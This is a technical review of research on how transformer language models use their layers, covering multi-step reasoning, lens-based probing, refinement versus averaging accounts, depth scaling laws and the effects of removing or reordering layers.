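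The stronger evidence comes from back-patching, which means copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and letting the model continue from there, so that the information passes through the intervening layers again. In up to 66 per cent of failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This count is generous, because a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs of a later and an earlier layer to try. The result still suggests that the layers a model can use for a reasoning step may end long before its final layer.

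### Family stories with two to ten steps

Curth and colleagues designed a test that let them control the number of reasoning steps and prevented the model from writing out intermediate steps. In a two-hop story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister. The model must then complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with the single token "daughter". They generated 100 stories for each chain length from two to ten hops and tested GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters.

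With the logit lens, family words became readable around two thirds of the way through the models. In most of the smaller models, accuracy was poor and began to rise at the same layer regardless of chain length. In some larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

They then used activation patching to follow information between tokens. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and copied single vectors from the original run into the altered one. If $\Delta$ is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, the recovery is

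$$R = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}\right)$$

A value of 1 means the copied vector fully restored the original answer. When patching the changed word no longer restores the answer, the word's information has already moved to other tokens. That information has reached the final position once patching there restores the answer. The layers between these two points combine information across tokens.

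In pretrained models, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer when the story was longer. On average it also reached the final position at an earlier layer, but not in stories with more varied relations. The models therefore began combining information earlier for longer stories, whereas the simplest version of the step account predicts that they would finish later.

Curth and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to the attention blocks and leaves the original weights unchanged, and full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. The last row gives GPT-2 XL's perplexity on text from Wikipedia.

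| | Pretrained | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to short chains readable in earlier layers | In some larger models | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Combining information in longer chains | Usually starts earlier | Starts earlier, ends later | Starts earlier, ends later, and uses the most layers |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 14.2 | 14.5 | Over 1,000 |

Both kinds of fine-tuned model learned the task, and both began combining relations during the story, before the question appeared. Full fine-tuning produced the clearest order, which was the reverse of the order in the story. The final position received information about the last relation first and about the first relation last.

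Using more layers did not make the models better at longer chains. On stories of 11 to 15 hops, the LoRA models remained accurate while the fully fine-tuned ones got worse. Curth and colleagues suggest that if a model has learned to use all its layers for ten hops, it may have none left for additional hops.

### Models trained on chains from scratch

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of different depths only on synthetic maths problems. Each problem lists quantities in random order, many defined in terms of others, and asks for one of them. The solution calculates only the quantities needed for the answer, one line at a time. Arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep the numbers small. In the harder data set, training solutions had up to 21 operations and test solutions up to 32.

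The table gives accuracy in per cent when the question comes after the problem. The parameter counts follow the rule 12 × depth × width².

| Layers | Width | Parameters | 21 operations | 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,920 | 177 million | 71.7 | 27.3 |
| 8 | 960 | 88 million | 99.1 | 82.2 |
| 12 | 768 | 85 million | 99.5 | 84.3 |
| 16 | 640 | 79 million | 99.6 | 88.5 |
| 20 | 576 | 80 million | 99.8 | 87.4 |

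The 4-layer model has about twice as many parameters as the others and does far worse, so here depth matters more than size. Ye and colleagues conclude that depth is crucial for mathematical reasoning. But most of the improvement comes between 4 and 8 layers, and going from 16 to 20 layers gives no improvement on problems with 32 operations. The step account predicts this pattern for a task with a limited number of dependent steps.

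Depth can matter even when the model writes out its calculations, because before it writes a line, it has to determine which quantities the answer depends on. The training solutions never show this step. Ye and colleagues looked for it with probes, small classifiers trained to tell from a layer's vectors whether the answer depends on a given quantity. In a 20-layer model, probes on early layers were accurate for quantities close to the question in the chain of dependencies, but only probes on deeper layers were accurate for quantities up to eight links away.

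Ye and colleagues appended the name of the quantity to the problem to run a probe, so the layers may have traced the chain in response to that name rather than in advance. The model's behaviour still supports their interpretation, because its solutions to problems like those in training contained almost no unnecessary quantities, which would be hard to achieve without planning. They add that models would need less depth if the training solutions spelled out the planning, and that eight steps do not necessarily take eight layers, since one layer may do several.

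Csordás and colleagues trained 244-million-parameter transformers from scratch on arithmetic and also found that later steps of a calculation used later layers. The models used more of their layers when training scored only the answers, not the wording of the questions. The researchers suggest that trying to predict unpredictable questions takes up capacity the model could otherwise use for the answer. They based this on inspecting four examples by eye.

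Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the same arithmetic had a much smaller effect. In individual examples, the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer, although a measure that took the largest effect over 20 examples made the computation seem much deeper.

### Combining familiar parts in new ways

Petty and colleagues found that increasing depth helps, up to a point, with compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar words and structures. Csordás and colleagues cite them for the claim that it does not help. Petty and colleagues fine-tuned their models of equal parameter count on four tasks, such as translating sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning. Deeper models generally did better on new combinations. On three tasks, performance levelled off after somewhere between two and six layers,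 at about the same depth for every model size.

Deeper models also predict ordinary text better, which might have explained the result. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned deeper models from earlier in training, when their perplexity matched that of a fully trained shallower model. The deeper models still generalised better, up to about six layers. This comparison used a single run for each depth.

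The negative summary is accurate for new sentence structures, which two of the tasks test separately from new uses of words. A new use might be "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence when the model has seen it only as the subject, and a new structure might be a clause nested more deeply than any in training. Depth helped almost only with new uses of words. Even deep models of the largest size failed on new structures, although it seems that additional steps should help with deeper nesting. The models may have learned rules that do not extend to deeper nesting, and more layers would not correct that.

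### How both kinds of result can hold

Some of the disagreement comes from measures that are too coarse for the expected effect. With pointer doubling, four hops need only one more layer than two. If the first 16 layers of a 32-layer model are equally important and the rest do nothing, the depth score is 8.5, and one more important layer raises it only to 9. Twenty examples per level could easily be too few to detect such a change. The score also counts only effects on later positions, so it would miss a final step that happens at the last position and affects only the next token.

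Curth and colleagues applied a cosine measure like that of Hu and colleagues to the family stories. The differences between short and long chains were clear in fine-tuned models but small and inconsistent in pretrained ones. Because coarse measures can detect strong effects, their coarseness cannot fully explain the weak differences in pretrained models. Pretrained models probably do adapt their use of depth less than models trained on the task.

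Training data may explain this. Every problem in Ye and colleagues' data requires the model to trace dependencies, so devoting layers to this helps during training. A language model trained on ordinary text needs the same layers for everything else in that text. The fine-tuned GPT-2 models illustrate the trade-off, since those that devoted the most layers to family relations could no longer predict ordinary text.

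The Dallas circuit shows that a language model can work through ordered steps, but one circuit doesn't show how often it does so. If only a few tokens in a thousand need such steps, an average over all tokens will look much the same for easy and hard texts.

When the models in Biran and colleagues' study answered correctly, the answers to both steps usually appeared in the first half of the layers. In Llama 3 70B, the second answer appeared around layer 31 of 80. In about half of the cases, an MLP update also directly favoured the predicted token, and the first such update came at layer 68 on average. So the model can do two steps in order and then use many layers to turn the result into a prediction, which is consistent with Csordás and colleagues' finding that the second half of the layers has little effect on later tokens.

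A deep model should therefore have room for many more steps, but on these questions Llama 3 70B does not seem to use most of its additional layers that way. The first answer appeared around layer 9 of 32 in the 8B model and around layer 27 of 80 in the 70B model. If the additional layers mainly allowed longer chains, the 70B model could have finished the first lookup by layer 9 and used the other 71 for further steps, but the lookup took about three times as many layers. This comparison covers only two models, which also differ in width.

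## Small corrections spread over many layers

Llama 3 70B may have needed more layers than the 8B model for the same lookup because a deeper model does the same work in smaller steps. If so, the extra layers make the result more accurate without adding new operations.

In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) use the term "iterative inference hypothesis" for the idea that each layer makes a small change to the residual stream that improves the current prediction. They trace the hypothesis to work from 2017 and 2018 on networks with residual connections, and they see it as compatible with the study of circuits. For example, an induction head could be one of several components that raise the probability of the same token.

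This account has two versions, which predict very different gains from depth. In one, the layers follow a smooth path, and more layers allow smaller steps. In the other, the layers produce similar but noisy estimates, and more layers give a better average. Both assume that predictions improve gradually from layer to layer, which researchers can check with lenses.

### Predictions in the middle of the model

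The logit lens misses information that is in a form the output matrix can't read. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, translates the vector first:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\,W_{\text{out}}\big)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$. Researchers fit them to make $p_l$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction, without changing the model's weights.

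In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the most likely next token at every layer. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75 per cent of cases, compared with about a third in the final output. Almost 80 per cent of these early choices had changed by the last layer, and rare tokens ranked first after the first layer nearly always changed. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

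A small correction can change the top token. If "the" has a probability of 6 per cent and "Paris" has 5 per cent, shifting one or two percentage points from "the" to "Paris" is enough to reverse their order. The high rate of change is therefore compatible with many small updates, but it does not show that the updates are small.

Some tokens became the most likely prediction at much earlier layers than others. The table gives the approximate layer at which the model's final prediction first ranked highest. Both models have 32 layers.

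| Token | Pythia 6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 | 20 |
| Fact with a one-token answer | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | 25 | 25 |

When Pythia gave a three-token answer, the first token came at about layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. This makes sense for an answer like "New York City", where the first token largely determines the rest. We would also expect this pattern if content words took more steps than function words, so the step account can explain the table just as well.

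Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that early and late layers have different functions. Using the tuned lens, they found that on multiple-choice questions the permitted answers rose to the top ranks in about the first half of the model, and the order among them settled later. To test this without a lens, they ran a model on a prompt that asked whether a text was positive or negative, and copied the vector at the answer position into a run on a question with the options A, B, C and D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the vector in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it in a late layer. The layer where the answer changed matched the tuned lens results in three of the four models, but not in Llama 3 8B. There would be no reason to expect these two phases if all layers merely refined one prediction.

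The lens results for the earliest layers are less certain because the two lenses disagree. With the logit lens, most of the top tokens in early layers were rare ones, from outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues explain that tens of thousands of tokens are rare, so a lens that cannot decode the vector will usually produce one of them. That explanation is reasonable, but the tuned lens has a similar problem. If its translator got no information from the vector, it would do best by always giving the model's average prediction, in which frequent tokens rank highest.

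To test whether training the lens had exaggerated frequent tokens, researchers trained a new lens in which the token "the" counted only a thousandth as much as usual. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers, which makes such exaggeration less likely. But the model itself does not apply the lens to its early vectors. "Guess" therefore describes how little one can predict from those vectors, and the model may never compute such a guess.

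Early vectors can also contain more than the logit lens shows. Balef and colleagues studied six transformers that make predictions from tables of data, and trained a separate output module for each layer. These modules performed well even on early layers, where the original output module did not, so some of the improvement from later layers in such a model comes from putting the answer into a form that the original module can use. The six transformers are smaller than most language models and differ in architecture, so the effect may not be the same size in language models.

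For larger language models, the best lens evidence comes from Csordás and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 70B, the logit lens prediction began to approach the final one around the middle of the model. From about the same point on, skipping a layer hardly affected later tokens. These layers still mattered for the current prediction, but they depended little on one another. This is close to the refinement account, at least for the second half of the layers.

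### Smaller steps along a smooth path

The first version of the account treats the model as a numerical solver. Suppose that the right way to transform the stream is a smooth path that starts at time 0 and ends at time 1. A model with $L$ layers covers it in $L$ steps of length $1/L$:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \frac{1}{L}\, f\!\left(h_l, \tfrac{l}{L}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the velocity, meaning the direction and speed of travel. The path bends during a step, but the layer moves in a straight line, which produces an error. Over a step of length $1/L$, the velocity changes by an amount proportional to $1/L$. The layer does not account for this change during the step, which lasts a time of $1/L$, so the error in one step is proportional to $1/L^2$.

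How the errors add up depends on whether they are related. If they all point the same way, $L$ errors of size $1/L^2$ add up to $1/L$. If they are independent, they partly cancel and their sum grows only with $\sqrt L$, which gives $\sqrt L / L^2 = 1/L^{3/2}$. Loss is lowest at the end of the correct path, so a small deviation raises it in proportion to the square of the deviation. The part of the loss that comes from limited depth should therefore fall as

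$$\frac{1}{L^2}\ \text{if the errors are aligned}, \qquad \frac{1}{L^3}\ \text{if they are independent.}$$

The errors a simple solver makes at each step usually have the same sign, so they add up. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its own size should reach 2.718 at time 1. A solver with 12 steps gives 2.613, one with 24 gives 2.664, and one with 48 gives 2.690. Every step falls short, and the total error roughly halves when the number of steps doubles, so a loss based on the square of the error would fall to about a quarter. A trained network can do better because training adjusts every step, but the independence of errors across its layers is still an assumption.

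Both results also assume that training has found the best available steps. If each layer still has an avoidable error in its speed, that error shifts the position by order $1/L$. Independent errors add up to order $1/\sqrt L$, so the loss falls only as $1/L$. If the errors all point the same way, extra layers do not help.

### Averaging similar estimates

The second version comes from research on image classifiers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, observed that each block of a residual network can either process a signal or let it pass unchanged. A network with two blocks gives

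$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

and one with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ routes from input to output. In a network with 54 blocks, more than 95 per cent of the routes pass through 19 to 35 of them. The shorter routes did most of the work in training. Veit and colleagues found that most of the gradient in a 110-layer network came through routes only 10 to 34 layers deep. The network also lost accuracy only gradually as they deleted or reordered blocks, so they compared it to an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions one averages.

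If the comparison is right, blocks side by side should work about as well as blocks one after another. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes a test of this on small images, using networks with 1.7 million parameters each. Two 110-layer networks had error rates of 6.61 and 6.37 per cent. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error rate of 6.42 per cent, and an 8-layer network with 23 in each block had 7.37 per cent. Most of the layers in the deep networks therefore did not need to come in sequence, but reducing the depth to eight clearly raised the error rate. The result may not hold for language models, whose attention layers also have to move information between tokens.

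Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, put the ensemble idea into a formula. If each layer's update is $F_i/L$, then

$$h_L = h_0 + \frac{1}{L}\sum_i F_i(h_0) + \frac{1}{L^2}\sum_{i<j} F_j'(h_0)\,F_i(h_0) + \dots$$

The first sum is an average over single layers, each reading the original stream. The second sum contains pairs of layers. $F_j'$ is the response of layer $j$ to a small change in its input, so each term measures how much layer $i$'s output changes layer $j$'s output. Later sums contain longer chains of layers.

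Dherin and Munn present the formula as a proof that greater depth means a larger ensemble, but it holds for any residual network with smooth layers, including one in which each layer depends heavily on the one before. The second sum also does not shrink as layers are added. A model with 48 layers has 1,128 pairs, and dividing by $48^2$ gives 0.49, close to the limit of one half. Whether the first sum dominates depends on the trained weights. Dherin and Munn also point out that the routes share parameters, so the routes are not independent, unlike the members of a real ensemble.

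The benefit of averaging is easy to derive if one assumes that the estimates are independent. Let $c$ be the correct total change to the stream. Layer $i$ estimates it as $c + \varepsilon_i$ and adds $1/L$ of its estimate, so the layers together add

$$c + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\varepsilon_i$$

If the errors average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of what remains is $\sigma^2/L$. Loss rises with the square of the error, so the depth-limited part of the loss falls as $1/L$. If any two layers' errors have a correlation of $r$, the variance is instead

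$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{L}\right)$$

and the first term remains however many layers there are.

Suppose that limited depth costs a 12-layer model 0.12 nats. The table shows what each version predicts for deeper models.

| Layers | Averaging, independent errors | Averaging, correlation 0.1 | Smooth path, aligned errors | Smooth path, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
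| 24 | 0.060 | 0.094 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| 48 | 0.030 | 0.081 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

With independent averaging, the first 12 extra layers lower the loss by 0.06 nats and the next 24 lower it by 0.03, so the gain per layer falls to a quarter. Even a slight correlation makes the extra layers much less useful. A fully trained smooth path would gain almost nothing after 48 layers.

### How much each layer changes the stream

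*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, by Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to determine which version fits language models. They first measured the angle between the residual stream before and after each layer. They reasoned that if layers build increasingly abstract results, simple tokens should stop changing early while difficult ones keep changing, and a deeper model should have the same early layers as a shallow one, with new layers added after them. Both versions of the refinement account predict that every layer makes a smaller update in a deeper model.

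The researchers ran the 24-layer model Pythia-410m on about 2 million tokens of web text. The first and last layers turned the residual stream by nearly 90 degrees, while the 22 layers between them each turned it by a similar, smaller angle, typically about 26 degrees. When the researchers grouped tokens by their pattern of angles, 99.6 per cent fell into a group that the middle layers changed evenly. The other 0.4 per cent stopped changing early, and those the researchers inspected were the first tokens of documents. Qwen2.5 and OPT models behaved similarly, although in OPT models the two groups were less distinct and the last layer turned the stream less.

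Across Pythia models with different numbers of layers $L$, the average angle in the middle layers fell roughly as $1/L$. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers do not build new levels of abstraction for most tokens.

Angles are weak evidence for this, since they measure the size of an update but not its content. Twenty-two layers could each do something different and still turn the stream by the same amount. Gupta and colleagues found that a determiner is often readable after layer 5, while predicting a noun takes until layer 20. An even pattern of angles would hide this difference. The stream at each position also carries information that later tokens will need, so it may keep changing after the next token is settled.

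Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the updates of neighbouring layers to distinguish the two versions of refinement. If the layers follow a smooth path, each small update should point in almost the same direction as the next. In Pythia-410m the angles were typically large, so neighbouring updates pointed in largely different directions.

This counts against a smooth path, but it is also awkward for simple averaging. If every layer estimated the same change $c$, all updates would share a component in that direction. Under the model above, the cosine of the angle between two updates is about

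$$\frac{|c|^2}{|c|^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the average squared length of the error. An angle of 84 degrees has a cosine of about 0.1, which makes $\sigma^2$ nine times $|c|^2$. After averaging over 22 layers, the remaining error would still be about 64 per cent as long as the correct change. Averaging can only work with such updates if most of the error lies in directions that hardly affect the output. Layers with different functions would also produce updates at large angles, and they would need no such condition.

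### A teacher and its students

Liu and colleagues saw that they had no standard for what counts as a large angle, so they built a small model where they controlled the right answer. A "teacher" network with 128 layers turned random vectors into probabilities for 128 outputs. "Student" networks with 6 to 48 layers then learned to reproduce these probabilities. All the networks had a width of 32 and consisted of MLPs with residual connections and no attention.

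In one version of the teacher, all layers had the same weights, so the vector followed a smooth path. In the other, each layer had its own random weights, and the vector moved more like a random walk. A student can't follow a random walk in larger steps, because the walk has no steady direction. The paper suggests that in that case each student layer approximates the whole transformation, and the errors average out.

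The students' loss was fitted to a constant plus a term proportional to $1/L^{\alpha}$. Another test used an improved student that estimates the midpoint of each step and computes its update from there. This midpoint method should help a solver, raising $\alpha$ to 4 if the errors are aligned and to 5 if they are independent, but it should not help averaging.

| Teacher | Predicted $\alpha$ | Measured $\alpha$ | Measured $\alpha$, improved student |
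|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights in every layer | 3 | About 3 after long training | About 4 |
| Independent weights | 1 | About 1 | About 1 |

The updates in the second teacher's students also resembled those in language models. Each layer turned the vector by a similar angle, the angle shrank in proportion to $1/L$, and neighbouring updates were nearly perpendicular.

These controls are well chosen, especially the improved student, because it changes the exponent in one case but not in the other. However, students of the smooth teacher also had large angles between neighbouring updates, smaller than the other students' but still far from zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that limited training or symmetries in the network may be the cause. Either way, large angles in a language model do not rule out a smooth path.

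Each student layer also adds about 8,300 parameters, so a 48-layer student may do better than a 24-layer one simply because it has more weights to imitate 128 random layers. Running the same MLPs in parallel would show whether their order matters. If the students average independent estimates, parallel MLPs should do about as well, as they did in the image networks of *Multi-Residual Networks*.

### The fit to Chinchilla's losses

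For real language models, Liu and colleagues used losses from the Chinchilla study, in which DeepMind trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text. Another group had reconstructed the data from the published figures. They assumed that width $w$, depth $L$ and the number of training tokens $D$ each contribute a separate term:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_w}{w^{\alpha_w}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + E_0$$

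Here $E_0$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited width, depth and data. A fit to 203 data points gave a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, a width exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08 and a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01. The formula differed from the actual loss by 0.4 per cent on average, and it did equally well on points held back from the fit. Counting $L-2$ layers instead of $L$, to exclude the first and last layers, which behave differently, gave a depth exponent of 1.1 ± 0.2.

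An exponent of 1.2 is close to the prediction for averaging. For a fully trained smooth path, the predicted exponent is 3 if the errors are independent and 2 if they are aligned. The value of 1.2 is six standard errors below 3 and nearly three below 2.

The precision is less certain than these figures suggest. The Chinchilla models get wider as they get deeper, so the fit has to separate the effects of width and depth even though they mostly change together. The researchers also excluded the 40 points with the highest loss, most of them from early in training, because these did not follow the same law. They chose this cutoff by watching how the uncertainty of the depth exponent changed, though excluding more points gave similar exponents. When they refitted the formula to 200 random resamplings of the data, the depth exponent averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a fifteenth of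 the uncertainty from the original fit. Both numbers are supposed to describe the same uncertainty, so at least one must be wrong.

A more basic difficulty is that a smooth path also gives an exponent of 1 while training is incomplete, so that exponent does not prove that the layers are averaging. This happened in the toy models, where the exponent was near 1 early in training and rose towards 3 later. When the teacher put most of its probability on a few outputs, learning was so slow that the exponent was still near 1 after 80,000 training steps.

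Liu and colleagues reply that they are interested in how loss depends on depth after training has converged, and that their formula has a separate term for data. But that term is correct only if limited training has the same effect at every depth, which is not true of a partly trained smooth path. Many next-token predictions are also sharply peaked, such as those at the end of a long word or a familiar phrase. The case against the smooth path therefore depends mainly on the angles between updates, and by that measure even the students of smooth teachers looked rough.

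They describe averaging as the likely explanation, but acknowledge that they did not derive the formula from first principles and cannot rule out other mechanisms that produce the same exponent and similar updates.

### Groups of layers with different functions

Liu and colleagues also allow for a weaker form of composition. The layers might form a few groups that carry out different steps in order, with averaging inside each group. A deeper model would then have larger groups but the same number of steps.

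Such a model would have the same exponent. Suppose that there are $G$ groups with $L/G$ layers each. The error variance of one group is $G\sigma^2/L$, and the errors of all the groups add up to

$$G \times \frac{G\sigma^2}{L} = \frac{G^2\sigma^2}{L}$$

Doubling the depth halves this whether there is one group or six. The measured exponent therefore does not show how many dependent steps a model performs. It suggests only that adding layers to the Chinchilla models did not add steps that reduced the average loss much faster than $1/L$.

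Researchers tested Pythia-12B on the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", and then restored the original vector at one position after one layer. Restoring a vector in the landmark's name helped recover the prediction in an earlier group of layers, and restoring the one at "downtown" helped in a later group. Between the two groups, the information had moved from the name to "downtown". They compared this with published results for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and found that the groups contained more layers in deeper models, roughly in proportion to depth.

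The order of the two groups is good evidence of composition, though only for one sentence in one model. The researchers tried six Pythia models, but the smaller ones did not give the right answer. The experiment is much weaker evidence of averaging. The effect of restoring a vector fluctuated from layer to layer within each group, and the researchers took this to mean that many layers store similar, noisy information. However, the residual stream keeps what earlier layers have written. If a single layer had retrieved the fact, restoring the stream after any of the next ten layers could still make the model answer "Seattle".

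### The same computation in more layers

If extra layers only make groups larger, a layer in the middle of a shallow model should correspond to one in the middle of a deep model. Csordás and colleagues tested this on two Qwen2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's stream from the small one's, and measured the relative error:

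$$\frac{\lVert h^{\text{large}}_l - M_{lk}\,h^{\text{small}}_k\rVert}{\lVert h^{\text{large}}_l\rVert}$$

Each layer of the small model best predicted the layer at the same relative depth in the large one, so a layer halfway through the small model best predicted the middle of the large model. If the large model had repeated the small model's computation in its first 28 layers and then gone further, the best matches would have been between layers with the same number, and the last 20 layers would have been hard to predict from any layer of the small model.

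Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model is more like a stretched version of the shallow one than a model that does entirely new computations. The diagonal supports the stretching, but testing for new computations would require knowing what the maps missed. The maps can only recover information that both models have, so anything new in the large model would appear as error at every layer. A good part of that error could also come from width, because the two models differ ninefold in size.

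Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, found stretching in a case where they could write down the correct computation. They generated artificial sentences from a tree. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of these expands into two more, and four levels produce a sentence of 16 tokens. The best possible way to predict the next token is to work up this tree from the tokens to the hidden symbols above them, then back down to the next token, which takes seven steps.

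The researchers trained eight-layer transformers on these sentences and used linear maps to check whether the layers contained the results of the seven steps. The steps' results appeared in roughly the expected order. The experiment also used two artificial languages with the same rules near the top of the tree and different ones near the bottom. A sentence and its translation had the most similar vectors in the middle layers, where the method reaches the top of the tree.

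Doshi and colleagues then varied the number of layers. In models with at least seven layers, this pattern of similarity kept its shape and stretched across all the layers. They note that predictions would get worse if a model had fewer layers than the computation requires.

These models stretch a computation made of different steps that depend on one another. Stretching therefore isn't evidence that all layers do similar things. The diagonal in the Qwen models is compatible with a sequence of distinct steps that each take more layers in the larger model. The minimum depth can also depend on the training data. A shortcut reduces the seven steps to five when every tree has the same shape, and models trained without mixed-language sentences seemed to use it.

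The artificial sentences would also test averaging more cleanly than ordinary text does, because researchers can calculate their lowest possible loss exactly. If extra layers average out errors, the gap between a model's loss and this minimum should keep halving each time the depth doubles beyond seven layers. The gap should instead stop shrinking once the model has enough layers if they serve only as steps. Doshi and colleagues compared the similarity patterns of models with different depths, but that comparison cannot distinguish these two outcomes.

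## What happens when layers are removed, skipped or reordered

Removing one of a trained model's layers or changing their order helps test whether extra layers mostly average out errors or carry out dependent steps. The model should keep working in the first case, but in the second it should fail at whatever needs the missing or misplaced step. Most models tolerate these changes well, which many researchers take as evidence that layers make small, repeated corrections. However, the changes raise the loss by more than benchmark scores suggest, and experiments that isolate the dependence between layers find that it is substantial.

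### What each change takes away

Two neighbouring layers $i$ and $j$ turn a stream $h$ into

$$h + g_i(h) + g_j(h) + \delta_{ij}(h)$$

where $g_i(h)$ and $g_j(h)$ are the updates that the layers would make separately, and $\delta_{ij}(h)$ is the amount by which layer $i$'s output changes layer $j$'s update. Each intervention alters a different part of this sum.

| Intervention | Result | Difference from normal |
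|---|---|---|
| Remove layer $i$ | $h + g_j(h)$ | Loses $g_i$ and $\delta_{ij}$ |
| Run both layers side by side | $h + g_i(h) + g_j(h)$ | Loses $\delta_{ij}$ |
| Swap the layers | $h + g_i(h) + g_j(h) + \delta_{ji}(h)$ | Replaces $\delta_{ij}$ with $\delta_{ji}$ |

Swapping two layers is harmless if they are independent or if they affect each other in the same way in either order. A harmless swap therefore does not prove that the layers are independent.

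If layers work by averaging, removing one of 32 should make the total change to the residual stream about 3 per cent too small, and removing eight should make it 25 per cent too small. Since loss rises with the square of this shortfall, removing eight layers should raise the loss about 64 times as much as removing one. Swapping two layers should do almost no harm. If layers are instead sequential steps, or if their heads compose, a swap should do nearly as much harm as a removal wherever the second layer depends on the first one's result. The harm should fall mainly on tasks that use that result.

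If extra layers help mainly by holding more parameters, removing layers should erase some knowledge, while swapping them should do little harm because it keeps every parameter. If standard training leaves the later layers with little influence, removing or swapping layers should do less damage the later they are.

### Removing a quarter of a model

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, ranked layers by how much they turn the residual stream. Their score, called Block Influence, is

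$$\text{BI}_l = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+1}\rVert}$$

over the tokens in a sample of books. A layer that hardly changes the direction of the stream scores close to zero. They deleted the lowest-scoring layers from four models until about a quarter of the parameters were gone, and did no retraining afterwards. The table gives scores before and after. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and XSum asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles.

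| Model | Parameters removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1% | 45.4 → 44.0 | 71.3 → 53.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.6% | 55.0 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 66.6 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 24.2% | 53.9 → 45.8 | 67.6 → 57.0 | 20.8 → 0.0 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 24.7% | 59.5 → 52.1 | 71.1 → 60.6 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

(The introduction to "ShortGPT" gives 52.2 instead of 54.7 for Llama 2 13B on MMLU.) Averaged over 13 tests, the models kept 85 to 92 per cent of their scores. This average overstates how much ability they kept, because on some tests the intact models scored no better than chance. For example, Llama 2 7B scored 50 per cent on a test with two options and 33 per cent on one with three, and removing layers cannot lower such scores much.

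The MMLU results count against the simplest version of the parameter account. The Llama 2 models lost a quarter of their weights and still answered almost as many questions correctly, so the knowledge they needed was apparently not in the removed layers. The collapse on XSum is harder to interpret because each token in a summary depends on the ones before it, so small errors build up. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank a few options.

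Men and colleagues also removed layers from a compressed version of Llama 2 7B and measured its perplexity and MMLU score. The last column gives the change in perplexity, converted to nats.

| Layers left | Perplexity | MMLU | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.03 | 43.2 | – |
| 31 | 8.37 | 42.9 | 0.04 |
| 29 | 9.44 | 42.3 | 0.16 |
| 28 | 10.24 | 41.6 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 11.42 | 43.2 | 0.35 |

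Removing five layers left the model's MMLU score unchanged but raised its loss by 0.35 nats. The benefit of depth usually appears as lower loss, so MMLU is a misleading measure of what these layers do. The increase in loss grew faster than the number of layers removed, as averaging predicts, but more slowly than the square of that number. This comparison is rough because the researchers removed the least influential layers first.

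The increase of 0.35 nats also overstates how much the five layers reduce the loss. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent implies that a model trained from the start with 16 per cent fewer parameters would have a loss only about 0.03 nats higher. Most of the increase probably occurs because the remaining layers were trained to work with the removed ones.

Men and colleagues found that removing layers did less harm than removing a similar share of the width, and concluded that models are more redundant in depth than in width. But they used different pruning methods for depth and width, and ran one of the width methods without its usual retraining, so the difference may be due as much to the methods as to the models.

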